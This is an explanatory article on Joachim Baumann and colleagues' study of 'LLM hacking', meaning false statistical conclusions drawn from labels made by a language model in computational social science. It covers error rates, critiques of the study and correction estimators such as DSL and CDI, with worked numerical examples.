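# Joachim Baumann's proposed remedies for LLM hacking in computational social science

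## How labels from a language model lead to wrong conclusions

Computational social science uses large collections of digital text and other data to study social questions. Much of the work starts with annotation, which means giving each text a label, such as "left-wing" or "not left-wing". Research assistants and paid crowdworkers used to do most of this by hand. Many researchers now use a large language model (LLM) instead, which is faster and far cheaper, and then run their statistics on its labels.

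"LLM hacking" means reaching a wrong scientific conclusion because of how the researcher set up the LLM, whether by accident or on purpose. The name echoes "p-hacking", which means trying one analysis after another until something comes out statistically significant. The term comes from *Large Language Model Hacking*, a paper that Joachim Baumann wrote with Paul Röttger, Aleksandra Urman, Albert Wendsjö, Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco, Johannes B. Gruber and Dirk Hovy (September 2025, revised that October). Baumann is a postdoctoral researcher in Stanford University's natural language processing group and works on computational social science, LLMs and algorithmic fairness.

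### From labels to a regression

One of the paper's own examples concerns British party manifestos. A researcher wants to know whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. First an LLM labels every sentence as economically right-wing or not. Then the researcher fits a logistic regression,

logit P(y = 1) = α + βx,

where y is the label and x is 1 for a Conservative sentence and 0 for a Labour one. If β differs from zero at the 5% significance level, the researcher reports a difference between the parties. The regression takes the labels as facts. Its standard errors allow for chance in which sentences ended up in the data, and they make no allowance for the LLM's mistakes.

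Those mistakes depend on the configuration, which is the full set of choices for labelling with an LLM: the model, the prompt, the decoding settings (such as temperature, which controls how random the output is) and the rule that turns output into labels. Many configurations look reasonable but give different labels.

To say when a conclusion is wrong, Baumann and colleagues needed something to compare it with. They ran the same regression on human labels for the whole dataset and treated its conclusion as correct, after dropping texts on which the human annotators disagreed. Against this reference regression, four things can go wrong:

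- A Type I error is a false positive: the LLM labels give a significant effect where the reference regression finds none.
- A Type II error is a false negative: the LLM labels miss an effect that the reference regression finds.
- A Type S error is a significant effect with the wrong sign.
- A Type M error is a significant effect with the right sign and the wrong size.

LLM labels can easily lead to a Type I error. In a hypothetical study, a researcher has 5,000 texts from each of two groups and asks whether one group expresses some opinion more often. In truth, 30% of the texts in both groups express it, but the LLM labels 40% of the first group's texts as positive and 30% of the second group's. The estimated difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 5,000 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about 1 point. Because the estimate is more than ten standard errors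 from zero, it would look like overwhelming evidence for a difference that does not exist.

The LLM in this example would still label 95% of the texts correctly if it wrongly marked 500 texts in the first group as positive and made no other mistakes. The spurious difference arises because all 500 mistakes are in one group. If the LLM had overcounted by 10 points in both groups, the difference would have stayed at zero. Increasing the sample to 100,000 texts would shrink the standard error to 0.3 points but leave the spurious 10-point difference unchanged, so the researcher would only become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

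Labeling mistakes that are equally common in both groups make real differences between them harder to detect, which usually leads to a Type II error.

### The experiment

To find out how often this happens with real texts, Baumann and colleagues first searched five databases for work on LLM annotation in the social sciences and narrowed 1,592 hits to 93 relevant papers. By their count, only four of these raised the problem of wrong labels distorting the statistics based on them. From the same pool they drew 21 public datasets, which include tweets, news articles, party manifestos, survey answers and essays that British eleven-year-olds wrote in 1969 about their future lives. The datasets gave them 37 annotation tasks and about 145,000 texts.

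They ran 18 models on these tasks, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The others were open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each task had five to seven prompts, for a total of 199. They reused prompts from earlier studies where these had been published, and had another OpenAI model write 72 paraphrases, which they checked by hand. They set the temperature to 0 and discarded any combination of model, task and prompt that gave unusable answers more than 1% of the time. This produced 13 million labels.

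The experiment tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one of two groups of texts in a dataset. About 48% of them grouped the texts using information that came with the data, such as the writer's gender or party. Software generated the rest by splitting texts by length, by whether they contained a certain word, or at random. Tasks with many categories needed a separate regression for each category against the rest, so testing every hypothesis with a few dozen configurations per task took 1.4 million logistic regressions.

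For each model the authors then worked out three shares. Type I risk is the share of hypotheses without an effect for which the LLM labels produced one. Type II and Type S risk are the shares of real effects that the LLM labels missed or reversed. The summary measure, LLM hacking risk, adds the three and divides by two. For GPT-4o that is

(0.263 + 0.317 + 0.043) / 2 = 0.31.

Dividing by two gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong answer for 26% of the hypotheses without an effect and 36% of those with one, an average of 31%. The same model would produce a different mix of errors in a field where most tested hypotheses are false.

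| Source of labels | Type I risk | Type II risk | Type S risk | LLM hacking risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.258 | 0.591 | 0.157 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.293 | 0.370 | 0.069 | 0.366 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.257 | 0.324 | 0.050 | 0.316 |
| GPT-4o | 0.263 | 0.317 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| Random labels | 0.080 | 0.930 | 0.043 | 0.526 |

The risk of a wrong conclusion ranges from about 31% for the largest models to 50% for the smallest, which do barely better than random labels. In the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the risk by almost 14 percentage points, and going on to 70 billion cut it by only another 5.

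Type I risk hardly changes with model size. It is 26% for both the 1-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Bigger models missed fewer real effects and got the direction of fewer wrong, but they produced about as many false positives as smaller ones. Random labels produced far fewer (8%), because random mistakes don't systematically favour one group. This difference is fairly direct evidence that the LLMs' mistakes are correlated with the groups being compared, as in the invented case above.

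Even when the LLM labels led to the correct conclusion, a significant effect with the right sign, the estimated effect size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the reference value.

The figures to cite are 31% and 50%, from the main text, although the paper's table of recommendations lists 27% and 47%. An appendix passage also gives GPT-4o's Type I risk as 19.7%, while the main results give 26.3%. Using 19.7% in the formula would make GPT-4o's overall risk 28%, so the figures in the table and appendix may well be left over from an earlier calculation.

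### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues also ran a regression to see which features of a case are associated with a wrong conclusion, but all the features together explained only 15% of the variance. Of the explained variance, 57% came from whether the reference regression had found a significant difference, which a researcher who has only LLM labels cannot know. The task accounted for 21%, the distance of the result from the significance threshold for 10%, and the model's F1 score (a measure of labelling accuracy from 0 to 1) for 8%.

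Whether the prompt included worked examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and whether it was detailed or brief accounted for 0.01%. Prompts matter more than these shares suggest, because the best and worst prompts for the same model differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average, and the regression attributes that difference to F1. The ranking also seems to depend heavily on two of the 37 tasks, which each have nearly fifty categories and together supply about two thirds of the cases in the paper's task-by-task counts. The headline risk figures avoid this problem because they average within each task first.

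High accuracy lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. In one task, models labeled whether a child's essay mentioned being a housewife. Some configurations reached an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

Error rates were highest near the significance threshold of 0.05. When the reference regression gave a p-value just above it, the Type I risk reached almost 70%. A researcher never sees that p-value, but conclusions were also least reliable when the p-value from the LLM labels was close to 0.05, so a borderline result is a useful warning sign. A result far from the threshold is only weak reassurance, because error rates there were still substantial. The false positive in the invented case was ten standard errors from zero, so no check for borderline results would catch it.

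### Are the hypotheses realistic?

In the essay *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card finds the main result convincing but doubts some of the hypotheses behind the averages. Few social scientists would ask whether long texts differ from short ones, or whether texts that contain a given word differ from those that don't. Worse, the length or the word may itself affect the LLM's labels, which makes the labels correlate with the groups by construction.

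This complaint about the 31% is fair, because in at least a dozen of the 37 tasks all the hypotheses were generated, and averaging by task gives those tasks the same weight as the others. But the mechanism Card describes also applies to splits that aren't artificial. Conservative and Labour politicians use different words too, so a real study of the two parties has the same problem.

Card also questions whether the experiment contains many true nulls. He follows the statistician Andrew Gelman in arguing that almost everything in social data is associated with everything else. On that view, most of the hypotheses "without an effect" have a small effect that the dataset cannot confirm, and some "false positives" are only small changes that cross an arbitrary significance threshold. Card would have liked separate results for the random splits, the only ones that guarantee no association. Those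 results would probably have looked reassuring but meant little. An LLM's mistakes cannot be systematically related to randomly chosen groups, so even a terrible LLM should give a significant result only about 5% of the time. If anything, the random splits lower the paper's Type I risk.

The paper's appendix has two robustness checks that bear on the threshold problem. In the first, Baumann and his coauthors combined the human and LLM labels in one regression and tested whether the two estimates of β differed. When the LLM labels had led to the wrong conclusion, the estimates were statistically distinguishable in 58% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. When the conclusion was right, the figure was 21% to 28%. So most wrong conclusions weren't just small differences that fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The evidence is weaker for false positives alone. With GPT-4o,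 only 45% of them involved distinguishable estimates, so a good part of Card's point still holds.

In the second check, they stopped treating the reference regression as certain. They estimated the probability that each effect exists in the wider population, used those probabilities to draw 1,000 sets of "true" answers, and recalculated the risks. The overall risk stayed about the same, but Type I risk rose, and Type II and Type S risk fell. Neither check separates the generated hypotheses from those based on real metadata, so neither answers the first objection.

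Card describes a parallel study that lends the paper some support. Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and colleagues at Purdue University also relabelled data from published work with various LLMs. They first compared the models with one another, without assuming that the human labels were right, and the regression results still varied widely. The instability is therefore hard to blame on Baumann's choice of hypotheses, though the study provides little evidence on whether 31% is the right number.

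### The age of the models

All 18 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the GPT-4o version is from August 2024. Much stronger models are now in use. Baumann and colleagues wrote that they saw no evidence the risk would disappear, but they tested no model stronger than GPT-4o.

Findings about LLMs go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) re-ran 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. The findings closest to annotation were ten about models as judges, reviewers and raters, of which three persisted or strengthened. Rating an answer is somewhat like labelling a text, but none of these results measure the effect on a later regression, and no one seems to have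 re-run Baumann's experiment on 2026 models. The 31% is therefore best read as a figure for GPT-4o and its contemporaries. Today's models may well do better, but the flat Type I column is a reason not to assume that they produce fewer false positives.

*Randomness in large language models* (Vilhuber, 2026) used LLMs to classify the sentiment of corporate filings, then examined regressions that used those labels. The same request can return different labels even when the prompt and visible settings stay the same. Setting the temperature to 0, as Baumann and colleagues did, removes the deliberate randomness but not other sources of variation, such as numerical rounding and unannounced model updates. This variation adds to the kinds Baumann's team compared, because a researcher who never changes the configuration can still get different labels.

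## Labelling a sample by hand

The most direct protection against an LLM's mistakes is to have people label some of the texts too. Published studies often do little of this. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined papers that used LLMs as measuring instruments and were published in eight flagship journals. The LLM's output was often central to the analysis, but the checks on it were inconsistent and limited.

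A researcher who can afford human labels has to decide how many texts to label, which ones, and what to do with the labels. Baumann and colleagues tried budgets of 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels and combined the other two choices into 21 techniques. Every text in their datasets already had a human label, so they could test each budget by revealing only a sample of the labels.

### The 21 techniques

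The researcher can use the hand labels in three ways. The human-only estimate is a regression on the hand-labelled texts alone. The uncorrected mix uses human labels where they exist and LLM labels everywhere else, treating them all as correct. A corrected estimator uses the human sample to measure the LLM's errors and remove their effect from the regression. Baumann's team tested two corrected estimators, design-based supervised learning (DSL) and confidence-driven inference (CDI).

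They crossed these uses with three sampling methods. The table shows how many techniques each combination produced.

| Sampling method | Human-only estimate | Uncorrected mix | Corrected estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 3 | 3 (DSL) |
| Low-confidence | 1 | 3 | 3 (DSL) |
| Active | 1 | 3 | 3 (CDI) |

Each method that uses LLM labels counts as three techniques, one for each way of choosing the model: picking one at random, always using GPT-4o, or using whichever model did best on the hand-labelled sample. In total, 18 techniques use an LLM and 3 do not.

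Random sampling gives every text the same chance of selection. For low-confidence sampling, the researcher asks the LLM to rate how likely each of its labels is to be right, from 0 to 1, and has people label the texts with the lowest scores. Active sampling starts with 25 hand-labelled texts and trains a small machine-learning model on them to predict where the LLM goes wrong. Texts with a high predicted error are more likely to go to human annotators, and the small model learns from each new batch. A tenth of the selection stays random for stability.

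The choice of sampling method made little difference to the results, even though the two elaborate methods are meant to direct human effort to where the LLM most needs checking. One likely reason is that the LLMs' stated confidence was not a very good guide to their accuracy. A random sample is also easier to analyse, because an ordinary regression on it describes the whole dataset. The same regression on a sample full of difficult texts can mislead unless the researcher records each text's chance of selection and weights for it.

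### Fewer false positives

With LLM labels alone or the uncorrected mix, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses without a true effect produced a significant result. This is slightly above the 26% to 33% for individual models in the main experiment, perhaps because the test of remedies left out small datasets at the larger budgets. With just 100 labels, the human-only estimate gave fewer false positives than the methods that used LLM labels, including the corrected ones. With 1,000 labels, its overall LLM hacking risk was about 20%, compared with 31% for the best LLMs without a remedy.

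The invented study from the previous section shows why the uncorrected mix helps so little. In that study, the LLM overcounted by 10 points in one of two groups of 5,000 texts. Suppose the researcher replaces 500 LLM labels in each group with correct human ones. The overcounted group's share falls from 40% to 39%, because nine tenths of its labels still come from the LLM. The spurious difference falls from 10 points to 9, which is still more than nine standard errors from zero.

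Baumann and colleagues call uncorrected approaches unsuitable for rigorous inference, yet they also recommend an uncorrected mix of human and LLM labels when missed effects are the bigger worry, as in replication studies. The first judgement seems better, because a method that finds an effect in about a third of the cases where none exists provides little evidence about the original finding.

### The cost in missed effects

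Discarding the LLM labels means discarding most of the data. If the true share is about 30% in both groups and people label m texts in each, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / m).

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference about 2.8 times its standard error, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The last column of the table gives the chance of detecting a difference when the true proportions are 30% and 35%.

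| Human labels per group | Standard error | Difference found with 80% power | Chance of finding a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 points | 26 points | 8% |
| 500 | 3 points | 8 points | 39% |
| 5,000 | 1 point | 3 points | over 99% |

A total of 100 labels is enough to detect only very large differences. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels. At one minute per text, labelling 1,000 texts takes about 17 hours, or twice that if two people label every text.

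These figures also show the weakness of setting a labelling budget as a percentage of the corpus. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically label 5% to 10% of the corpus, for use with a corrected estimator. That is a sensible 500 to 1,000 texts in a corpus of 10,000, but only 30 to 60 in a corpus of 600, which is too few for most purposes. For a human-only estimate, the number of labels matters far more than their share of the corpus, so it makes more sense to choose the smallest difference worth finding and calculate how many labels are needed to detect it.

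With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk is 20%, but many real effects are still missed. The overall risk is half the sum of the three risks, so they add up to about 40%. If false positives account for about 5 points, as the 5% significance threshold suggests, the human sample missed or reversed about 35% of the real effects. GPT-4o's labels missed or reversed 36% in the main experiment. Human labels therefore seem to help mostly by reducing false positives.

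Baumann's team tested whether researchers could do as well more cheaply by keeping the LLM labels and using a stricter significance threshold. They varied the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.4 and found that, with 1,000 human labels, using only those labels still gave the lowest Type I risk for any given level of missed and reversed effects. With very few human labels, however, adding labels from a strong LLM could lower the overall risk.

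Newer models may do better in this comparison. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B. They measured how far each method's regression coefficients were from those of a regression on all the human labels. For hate speech comments and reports of protest events, they compared uncorrected LLM labels with samples of 300 and 450 human labels. The LLM labels gave closer coefficients in five of six cases. On the protest reports, the typical error was 3.5 percentage points with Sonnet 5's labels and 5.2 with the human sample.

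A smaller typical error doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. In the invented study, an estimate from 50 human labels per group is typically off by 9 points, about as much as the estimate from the LLM labels, which is off by 10. But the human-only regression has a standard error of 9 points, so the researcher knows not to make much of the result, while the LLM regression has a standard error of only 1 point.

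Wang and Li also combined the human labels with the LLMs' probabilities in a version of DSL, which beat the human sample alone in all nine comparisons. This result is harder to reconcile with Baumann's ranking.

### Choosing a model with the sample

The human labels can also serve as a test set. The researcher runs several models on the hand-labelled texts, picks the most accurate one, and uses it for the rest. In Baumann's experiment this lowered the overall risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. GPT-4o was picked in 49% of cases, though this figure is slightly inflated because it won all ties.

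Four points is a modest gain from running 18 models, but the alternatives are not obviously better. Baumann and colleagues advise using the largest model available, and larger models did have lower risk in their data. But *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which re-ran a published text analysis with many different methods, found no relation between an LLM's size and its performance, and concluded that it is hard to justify a choice of model in advance. Testing models on one's own texts at least provides some evidence for the choice.

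Accuracy is only a rough guide to what the researcher needs. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing "a particular error profile", because even frontier models disagree with one another and probably have different biases. Two equally accurate models can differ in whether their mistakes are concentrated in one group, and this concentration creates a false difference between groups.

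Counting the mistakes separately for each group is therefore useful, though small samples limit what this can show. In the invented study, 50 hand-labelled texts per group would reveal about five LLM mistakes in the first group and none in the second. If the error rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. With 500 texts per group, the count would be about 50 mistakes against none, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

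### Why agreement is not enough

Researchers often report how well their human annotators agree with one another, usually as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between alpha and LLM hacking risk, and they advise against inferring from high agreement that a task is clear enough to hand to an LLM.

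The advice is sound, but the correlation is weak support for it. The team had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, so alpha is exactly 1 for all but five of the tasks where it is known. With so little variation in alpha, a relationship would be hard to find even if it existed. In *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card says the perfect scores are not credible and guesses that the annotators had discussed their differences first. The filtering is a simpler explanation for many of them. A better argument against relying on alpha is that it measures whether people apply a category in the same way, which gives no information about where an LLM will go wrong.

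*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduces the alt-test, which is designed to decide whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. The test takes each annotator in turn and compares that person's labels and the LLM's labels with those of the remaining annotators. The LLM "wins" if it does significantly better than the person after an allowance, ε, for being cheaper. Baumann's team set ε to 0.1, so an LLM could win while being slightly worse. An LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

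Baumann and colleagues applied the test to the five tasks on which annotators did not always agree. In most of them, models that matched the annotators better also had a lower risk of wrong conclusions. The share of annotators a model beat, which decides whether it passes, was more weakly related to that risk, and passing did not guarantee a correct regression. The LLM in the invented study, for example, might well beat most individual annotators and still produce an incorrect regression.

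The original test needs the same people to label every text. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement by repeatedly replacing one human label per text with the LLM's and checking whether agreement in the panel falls. In trials with 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, the LLMs passed in about half of the setups. About 100 items were often enough, so the test can check label quality with little labelling. But it also measures agreement and does not account for the groups that the regression will compare.

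### How far to trust the human-only result

Baumann's experiment treats the remaining human labels as free of error, which Card considers its most obvious problem. A strong model may well be more reliable than crowdworkers or paid undergraduates, and some of the datasets come from papers written to show that. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a specialised task about evaluative language, a carefully designed LLM procedure was consistently more accurate than linguists in training and about as good as a senior researcher. But it concludes that agreement was too low overall for either kind of label to be reliable enough to train a classifier.

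This assumption helps the human-only estimate in particular, because its labels come from the same people as the labels in the reference regression. Suppose crowdworkers recognise Conservative manifestos by their style and mark too many of the sentences in them as right-wing. The sample and the reference regression will then contain the same bias, so the human-only estimate will count as correct, while an LLM that judged each sentence on its content would count as wrong. The experiment shows that a sample of human labels usually leads to the same conclusion as having the same people label everything, but that conclusion may be wrong if their labels are biased.

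Missed effects were the LLMs' most common error, so Card wonders whether some of the original papers had p-hacked findings that the LLM labels rightly failed to reproduce. This could explain only some of the misses, because software generated about half of the hypotheses.

The filtering also removed ambiguous texts. The manifesto tasks, for example, kept only sentences on which more than 80% of the crowdworkers agreed. A researcher with a real corpus has to label the ambiguous sentences too, and will make mistakes. If an annotator gets 10% of the labels wrong at random in both groups, the measured difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth, and detecting it takes about two thirds more labels than the table above shows. Ambiguous texts presumably make LLM labels worse too, so it is unclear which method the filtering favours overall.

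The size of the datasets more clearly favors the human sample. Baumann's team let the sample make up as much as 70% of a dataset. At 1,000 labels, 15 of the 37 tasks were too small and dropped out, so the results for 100 and 1,000 labels cover different sets of tasks. In four of the remaining 22, the sample included more than half of the texts. One of those four has 1,599 news articles, so a regression on 1,000 articles will usually agree with a regression on the full set, including on findings that are due to chance.

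The largest datasets had about 10,000 texts after the team cut them down, so 1,000 labels were always at least a tenth of the data. Researchers turn to LLMs mainly for much bigger collections. In a corpus of a million tweets, 1,000 labels cover 0.1% of the texts, and labelling the whole corpus by hand could reveal differences of a fraction of a percentage point that the sample has almost no chance of detecting. The human-only estimate would miss a larger share of real effects there than it did in Baumann's tests, but its protection against false positives doesn't depend on corpus size.

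## Correcting the regression for the model's errors

The human-only estimate leaves out thousands of LLM labels, most of which may be right. A corrected estimator includes them and uses the human-labeled sample to adjust for their errors.

### How the errors cancel

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning (DSL). A simplified version shows the idea. It replaces each LLM label with

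corrected label = LLM label + (R/π) × (human label − LLM label).

Labels are 1 or 0, R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for a person to label. The LLM label changes only if a person labelled the text and disagreed with it. If π is 1%, the correction is multiplied by 100 to account for similar mistakes in the texts that nobody checked.

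In the invented study, the LLM's false positives raise the first group's share from 30% to 40%. Suppose the LLM also makes mistakes in the second group, with false positives in 5% of the texts and false negatives in another 5%, so the share there stays at 30%. People label 50 texts per group.

On average they catch five false positives in the first group. Each of those five texts gets a corrected label of 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99 instead of 1. These corrections lower the group's total from 2,000 positives to 1,500, the correct 30%. In the second group the corrections balance out. The false 10-point gap disappears on average, although any single sample will contain a few more or fewer mistakes than average.

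The general argument is short. R equals 1 with probability π, so R/π averages 1, and the average corrected label is

LLM label + 1 × (human label − LLM label) = human label.

The LLM label drops out whatever errors it contains, even if they correlate strongly with the groups. This requires that the researcher knows π for every text and that π is never zero. A random sample meets both conditions, but hand-checking whichever texts look odd meets neither. The low-confidence version of DSL that Baumann and colleagues tested may have violated the second condition. Their main text describes labelling only the texts with the lowest confidence scores, which would give the others no chance of selection, but an appendix assigns every text a chance.

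### How much precision the LLM adds

The corrected estimate is only as precise as the measurement of the LLM's errors. In the first group, human label minus LLM label is −1 for 10% of the texts and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In the second group it is −1 for 5% and +1 for 5%, a variance of 0.10. With 50 human labels per group, the standard error of the correction is

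√((0.09 + 0.10) / 50) ≈ 0.062,

or about 6 points. Chance variation in the 10,000 LLM labels adds almost nothing to this.

| Analysis | Average estimate if no difference exists | Standard error | Difference found with 80% power | Chance of finding a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM labels, uncorrected | 10 points | 1 point | – | – |
| Human-only, 50 per group | 0 | 9 points | 26 points | 8% |
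| Corrected, 50 per group | 0 | 6 points | 17 points | 13% |
| Human-only, 500 per group | 0 | 3 points | 8 points | 39% |
| Corrected, 500 per group | 0 | 2 points | 6 points | 67% |

The last two columns are blank for the uncorrected labels because that regression shows a difference almost every time, whether or not one exists. For the others, correction helps about as much as doubling the number of human labels.

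A less accurate LLM would help less, and could even make the estimate less precise. The relevant variance is p(1 − p) for the human-only estimate, where p is the share of positive texts, and roughly the LLM's error rate for the simple correction. The correction therefore helps only if the LLM mislabels less than about 21% of the texts when p is 30%, less than 9% when p is 10%, and less than 2% when p is 2%. For a rare category, even an LLM with high accuracy can fail this test.

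The full DSL method has some protection against this. It replaces the LLM label in the simplified formula with a prediction from a small machine-learning model. This model is trained on the human sample to predict the human label from the LLM label, the grouping variable and anything else known about the text. If the LLM labels are useless, the model can learn to ignore them. To keep a text's own human label out of its prediction, DSL splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. The errors still cancel if the predictions are poor, because the prediction drops out of the average just as the LLM label did.

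The original method is for studies where the label is the outcome of the regression and the whole corpus is available from the start. A study that uses the label as an explanatory variable needs a different correction.

### Confidence-driven inference

CDI, the method of Gligorić and coauthors, uses the active sampling described earlier, which favours texts that the LLM probably got wrong, because labelling texts it almost certainly got right reveals little about its errors. Each text therefore has its own chance of selection, π.

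CDI also has a tuning weight, λ, for how much to trust the LLM. In the simplest case the corrected label becomes

λ × LLM label + (R/π) × (human label − λ × LLM label).

The errors cancel for any λ. A value of 1 gives the simplified DSL formula, and a value of 0 leaves out the LLM's labels. CDI uses the value between 0 and 1 that makes the estimate most precise. With random sampling in the invented study, the best λ is about 0.76, which lowers the standard error from 6.2 points to 5.8. If the LLM's labels were coin tosses, the best λ would be 0, and keeping it at 1 would give a standard error of nearly 14 points, compared with 9 for the human-only estimate.

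Uneven sampling can let one mislabelled text distort the estimate. Baumann's team drew a tenth of the selection uniformly, so if the average chance of being sampled is 1%, a text that seems correctly labelled might have a chance of only 0.1%. If that text is sampled and the LLM has mislabelled it, the mistake counts up to 1,000 times. In a group of 5,000 texts, it could move the estimated share by 20 percentage points.

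### Fewer false positives, more missed effects

In Baumann's tests, the uncorrected mix had a false positive rate of 30% to 38%. CDI brought this down to the nominal 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also reduced it sharply. But the corrected estimators' Type II error was up to 60 percentage points higher than the mix's.

Some of the lost ability to detect effects was never real. The uncorrected regression finds so many differences, real or not, because its standard error ignores the LLM's mistakes. Once the standard error in the invented study rises from 1 point to 6 to account for those mistakes, many real effects are too small to tell apart from LLM error. In *Language Model Hacking*, Card similarly argues that the useful comparison for standard errors is with the human labels alone, since the uncorrected regression almost certainly contains systematic error.

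The paper's summary measure makes the corrected estimators look especially bad. A method with 5% Type I error, 90% Type II error and no sign errors has an LLM hacking risk of

(0.05 + 0.90 + 0) / 2 = 0.475.

Random labels scored 53%, and a researcher who reported "no effect" every time would score 50%. Uncorrected GPT-4o scored 31%. To beat that, a method with 5% false positives has to find at least 43% of the real effects, which is difficult with only 100 human labels. An estimator can therefore control false positives as intended and still score almost as badly as random labels. For a researcher who considers a false claim worse than a missed effect, the separate error rates are more informative than the combined score.

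In the September 2025 abstract, Baumann and his coauthors called correction techniques "largely ineffective" at reducing LLM hacking risk. In the October revision, they wrote that these techniques "can restore valid inference", and kept the warning about the trade-off. The later wording is fairer, because neither DSL nor CDI is meant to find more effects than the human labels can support.

### Why correction did not beat the human sample

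Correction did no better than the human labels alone, which is harder to explain. Card calls this "a bit of a mystery". As he reads Baumann's results, DSL was slightly worse than the human-only estimate on both false positives and missed effects. In theory, an estimator that uses the same human labels plus extra information should tend to do better.

Elsewhere, correcting for the model's errors has usually given more accurate estimates than using the human labels alone. Egami and colleagues tested DSL on bills from the US Congress with labels from GPT-3 that were only 68% accurate. DSL's typical error was 14% lower than that of the human-only estimate, and 31% lower when the prompt included five worked examples. They also used 100 human labels per dataset to estimate how common various categories were. On misinformation, where the LLM was 78% accurate, DSL cut the typical error from 5.0 percentage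 points to 4.3. On toxicity, where it was 57% accurate, the error fell only from 5.0 to 4.9.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, using four datasets and labels from four models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Besides DSL, they tested prediction-powered inference (PPI), which corrects the LLM labels directly, much like the simplified formula. Both methods beat the human-only estimate on average, and DSL did best. But on the misinformation dataset, DSL was worse than the human-only estimate at every sample size, and the team could not explain why. This fits Card's guess that a few bad cases may be distorting Baumann's average.

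The number of human labels probably matters too. The benchmark used at least 200 because the methods became unstable below that, while three of Baumann's six budgets were 100 or fewer. Card quotes a higher threshold from the parallel study by Yang, Xu and colleagues, who found that most studies need "around 800 to 1,000" labels before DSL helps. This surprises him, because the corrected estimates should be unbiased with any number of labels.

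Corrected estimates can be unbiased and still give too many false positives. Suppose the LLM's only mistakes are wrongly labeling 2% of the first group's texts as positive. A sample of 50 texts from that group has a 36% chance of containing none of these mistakes. The correction and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the researcher is left with the uncorrected regression, which has a false difference of 2 points and a standard error of about 1 point. More than half of these results would be significant. Overall, about one study in five would report a difference that doesn't exist, four times the nominal rate. With 500 labels per group, a sample with no mistakes would be extremely unlikely.

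Small samples are a bigger problem when categories are rare. Eight of Baumann's 37 tasks have eight or more categories. In the two with nearly fifty, a sample of 100 contains about two texts from a typical category, so the model inside DSL has almost nothing to learn from. When DSL failed for lack of labelled data, the team tried other ways of splitting the sample. When CDI's calculations broke down, they set λ to 0, so some of the CDI results are based on human labels alone.

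Larger budgets caused the opposite problem in small datasets, where the human sample could include up to 70% of the texts and the remaining LLM labels added little information. If people labelled half of each group in the invented study, correction would lower the standard error by 15%, compared with about a third if they labelled 1%.

Neither problem explains the results for 1,000 labels in a dataset of 10,000 texts. Weak LLM labels may partly explain them, since one version of each corrected technique used an LLM picked at random from all 18 models, some of which barely beat random labels. Results broken down by dataset and model would help to settle this.

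Correction looks more promising with the newer models that Wang and Li tested. DSL was still more accurate than their human-only estimate every time when it used yes-or-no LLM labels instead of probabilities. Correcting those labels directly, without a learned prediction, gave larger errors than the human sample in all six comparisons on hate speech comments and protest reports, though the difference was small for the protest reports. A researcher who uses the simplified formula could therefore lose precision by adding the LLM.

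Wang and Li's main proposal is to keep the probability that the LLM gives each category. A text with a 55% chance of being hate speech then counts differently from one with a 99% chance. This lowered the error of direct correction by 3% to 21% and of DSL by 1% to 4%. It needs no extra human labelling, so it seems worth doing, but most of DSL's advantage comes from the learned prediction.

The study's comparison between DSL and the human-only estimate may favour DSL. The human-only estimate uses the correction formula with a constant guess in place of a prediction, which can be less precise than an ordinary regression on the labelled texts when there are several explanatory variables.

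The human-only estimate probably did better in Baumann's tests because of small samples, weak models and rare categories. Better LLMs would leave less error to measure with human labels, so this ranking is among the paper's findings most likely to change with current models.

### Errors in the human labels

Errors in the human labels probably don't explain the puzzle, because Baumann's tests treated those labels as correct for every method. Such errors do matter in real studies, because DSL moves the LLM labels towards the human ones, and any bias the annotators share ends up in the corrected estimate.

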